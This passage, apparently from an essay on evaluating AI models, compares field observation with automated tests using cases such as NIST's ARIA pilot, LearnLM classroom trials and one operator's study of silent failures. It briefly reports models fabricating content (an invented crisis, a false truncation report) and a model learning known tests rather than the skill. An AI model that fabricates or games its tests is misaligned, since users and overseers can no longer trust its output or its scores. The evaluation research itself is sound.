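The case supports listening to qualitative evidence, but it is weaker evidence for field observation, because the testers were employees who chatted with the model themselves and nobody watched users. The testers may also be less reliable than they look in hindsight, since OpenAI does not report how often they felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. If somebody felt uneasy before every release, a rule that blocked releases because of unease would prevent any release.

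A more practical rule would be to start a short investigation when a tester feels uneasy about a new version. The tester points to particular exchanges, a colleague writes variations on them, and researchers watch a few people discuss real decisions with the old and new versions. Whether this would have worked in April 2025 depends on which decisions people brought to the sessions. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not focused on how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Regular visits to users could have revealed that change earlier.

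### NIST's ARIA pilot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tried to combine users' experiences with ratings in one evaluation. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Each application was a chatbot for planning meals, planning a trip, or discussing a TV series without giving away the plot.

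NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, they received fixed prompts, such as requests for a barbecue menu suitable for someone with a nut allergy. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people chose their own series, meal or trip, chatted until they felt they had what they needed, and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot.

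The full report from NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications. These are the field-test scores, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable:

| Application | Annotators' score | Users' score |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| TV series | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Users seem to have been more lenient than annotators about trips and meals, and harsher about television. Some of this comes from how the scores were combined. The scores for individual questions imply that NIST took the mean of the annotators' seven questions but the median of the users' five. Using the mean for both would make the users' scores 2.33, 3.33 and 2.46, so users would be more lenient about all three applications. A question about superfluous information also raised the annotators' scores. It scored about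 7.4 for every application, and the users' questionnaire had no equivalent.

The answers to individual questions are more useful to a developer. Users of the TV application thought it was accurate (1.67) and did not report spoilers (0), but they scored it 5.00, the middle of the scale, on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. This may be because the application avoided spoilers by not telling them much. A test that checked only for accuracy and spoilers would have missed these middling ratings.

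The widest gap was between the meal planner's score on the fixed prompts (6.30) and its users' score (2.03). *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the pilot's scoring method, offers three possible explanations. The users may have missed problems that the annotators caught, the model may do badly on scripted single prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled what people ask when they plan meals. It isn't possible to tell from the scores which is right. An expert could check the users' meal plans against their stated diets, and an observer could find out what the users cooked.

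The samples were also small. Greenberg and colleagues report 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and they advise against ranking the models because the scores don't yet account for uncertainty. When NIST asked trained annotators whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 initial judgments (15%).

ARIA's field testing is closer to a laboratory study than to field observation. The draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes the setting of these tests as "quasi-real world conditions". The questionnaire asked people how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, which measures intention. The tasks also stood in for more serious ones. A TV spoiler, for example, represented information a model should withhold, such as details of dangerous biological materials.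 Using stand-ins protects participants, but people may check an answer about a TV series less carefully than one about their medicine.

In the pilot, NIST worked out how the annotators' questions related to the users' questions only after the testing. It now plans to do this while writing the questions. For the coding step, a developer should likewise have observers, raters and the automated judge answer some of the same questions, so that their scores can be compared.

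In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. An organisation that wants to run its own could use it as a starting point.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), written by two people who worked on the pilot's plan, proposes a larger version called the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation. Large online panels would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Participants would describe how they used, adapted or abandoned the tools, rather than label answers. The forum would turn these accounts into regular indicators of how useful the systems are and how much friction they cause.

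Schwartz and Waters argue that usability studies and pilots seldom influence other evaluations because each one collects and organises its findings differently. A standard coding sheet would help. But their white paper describes plans and has no results yet, and both work for a company called Civitaas Insights. Online panels also miss many of the people whom local organisations can reach.

### Interviews and classroom trials

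Developers have also run large user studies. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that it had used Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about how they work with AI. An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions, talk to far more people than a human researcher could, and hold each interview when it suits the participant.

An interview collects what people remember, believe and are willing to say, so it is still not an observation. Anthropic's interviewees described AI as assisting them, rather than doing tasks for them, more often than the company's analysis of Claude conversations suggested. The interviewees and the users in that analysis were different groups, so this doesn't prove that the interviewees were mistaken. But METR's programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and they would have repeated that belief to an interviewer.

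Interviews are most useful at the start and end of the routine. Early interviews can reveal uses the developer didn't know about, which helps it choose whom to visit. Interviews after a session can show why a person ignored an answer that looked right.

Google has studied its teaching model, LearnLM, in classrooms. In a 2025 trial with the education company Eedi, UK secondary school students got help with mathematics by chat. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages and could rewrite them before students saw them, and the researchers measured how students did on later problems.

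This design is useful to a developer because it measures an outcome and because every message that a tutor rewrote is a possible test case with a better answer attached. But a tutor who reads the chat doesn't see a student copying from a neighbour or staring out of the window, so an observer in the room would still be useful. The trial also doesn't show how students would fare with LearnLM at home, where no tutor checks the messages.

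A guide that the Center for Global Development helped write for AI projects in poorer countries also separates use from outcome. According to the Center's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*, the guide helps organisations find out whether a tool works as intended, whether people engage with it and whether it improves outcomes. Interviews mainly help assess engagement. The classroom trial also tested an outcome, whether students learned.

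### One operator who read the output

Wu's study offers some evidence about what regular observation adds to automated tests. The system studied ran about 40 scheduled jobs for its owner, such as preparing a daily digest and sending it to his phone. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks. Over eight weeks in 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated indicators still looked normal. The failures went unnoticed for anywhere from 13 hours to 60 days.

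In one incident, an error message ended up among the notes that a language model was summarising. The model turned it into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The software registered no failure because each component had run as programmed.

About 70% of the silent failures were discovered when a person read the output and noticed something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no programming allowed. He reports that he continued to find more this way than the automated checks did.

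He also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. The model found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had two faults, one of which led it to report that a text had been cut off when it hadn't.

This is one operator's case, and the 70% is a rough share of a small number of incidents. Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed, so the checks were bound to do badly. He built the system, used it and classified the failures himself with help from Claude, without independent coders. He also knew what the output should look like, which most users don't, so the result would probably not apply to someone reading a hospital letter for the first time. The case does suggest that the staff who build an assistant should regularly use it for their own tasks, which takes almost no extra resources.

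### Cost and speed

Any large developer could run a modest programme of observation, although Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that studies with human participants can require a substantial upfront investment. A team that observed 12 people a month might spend, for each person, 3 hours of a researcher's time on the visit and arrangements, 2 hours on diary calls and 6 hours on coding (3 for each of two coders). The total is 132 hours a month, a bit less than one full-time job, with travel, translation and expert reviewers as additional expenses. If each person made ten diary entries, the team would collect 350 outcomes in about three months.

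A small company that can't afford even that could begin with five sessions and a follow-up question to a random sample of users, but it would then have too few outcomes to correct a judge's count.

The objection to field observation that is harder to answer is that the model will have changed before the results arrive. By late April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so a three-month study during that period would often have described a version that users no longer had.

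The developer can avoid this problem by visiting users all year, independently of releases. Each new version then has to pass the tests written from earlier visits, and running them takes only hours. Many of those tests will stay relevant because people's habits and circumstances change more slowly than models do. Travellers will still forget to mention their flights to a better model, though it may be better at asking about them.

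The judge's error rates go out of date faster because they depend on how the assistant writes. The developer can recheck them whenever a new version arrives, starting with the most recent outcomes. For the first few weeks it will have to rely on the old rates, so it should be wary of a narrow pass. If a change affects the assistant's personality or gives it new abilities, waiting two weeks to watch a dozen people use the new version is probably worthwhile, but the wait is hardly necessary for a faster version of the same model.

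### Privacy

Choosing participants from the logs requires a person or program to read private conversations. A message that began "We noticed you have been asking about chemotherapy" would frighten people, even if they had agreed to research in the terms of service. The developer can instead invite a broad random sample, ask volunteers which subjects they are willing to discuss, and look at their conversations only with their permission.

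Observing only volunteers makes the sample less representative, because people with the most sensitive problems are likely to refuse. The developer can compare volunteers with other users on simple measures, such as how often they use the assistant and in which language, and report the differences.

Recordings need more protection than the findings do. A test case needs only an invented letter that would cause the same misunderstanding, not the woman's real letter or her mother's name. The developer can delete most recordings once the coders have finished and it has rewritten the failures as test cases. It then can't recheck old cases when someone questions a code, so it should agree on a deletion date with participants at the start.

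### Tests that go stale

A developer has good reason to train its model on the failures it observes, but tests based on those failures then become a weaker guide to how the model performs on anything else. The model may learn to add "no milk" to every hospital answer, for example, and still not explain what "nil by mouth" means.

Secret variants give some warning when a model has partly learned the tests themselves, as when it passes 95% of the tests the training team has seen but only 70% of the secret variants. The developer should replace these variants from time to time, because a team that repeatedly picks the version that scores best on them will gradually fit the model to them too.

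A second warning sign appears only in the field. If the model passes both the known tests and the secret variants but new participants still run into the same failures, the tests no longer represent the problem.

Even fresh tests mostly guard against failures that somebody has already found. When Wu reviewed 15 of his incidents, he found that his earlier checks would have fully prevented none of them, while the checks he added afterwards would at least largely block a repeat of 13. In 12 cases, the earlier checks had missed the failure because nobody had thought to check for anything of that kind. A developer that stopped visiting people once its test scores were high would still be protected against a repeat of the milky tea misunderstanding, but it would have no regular way to discover new ones.
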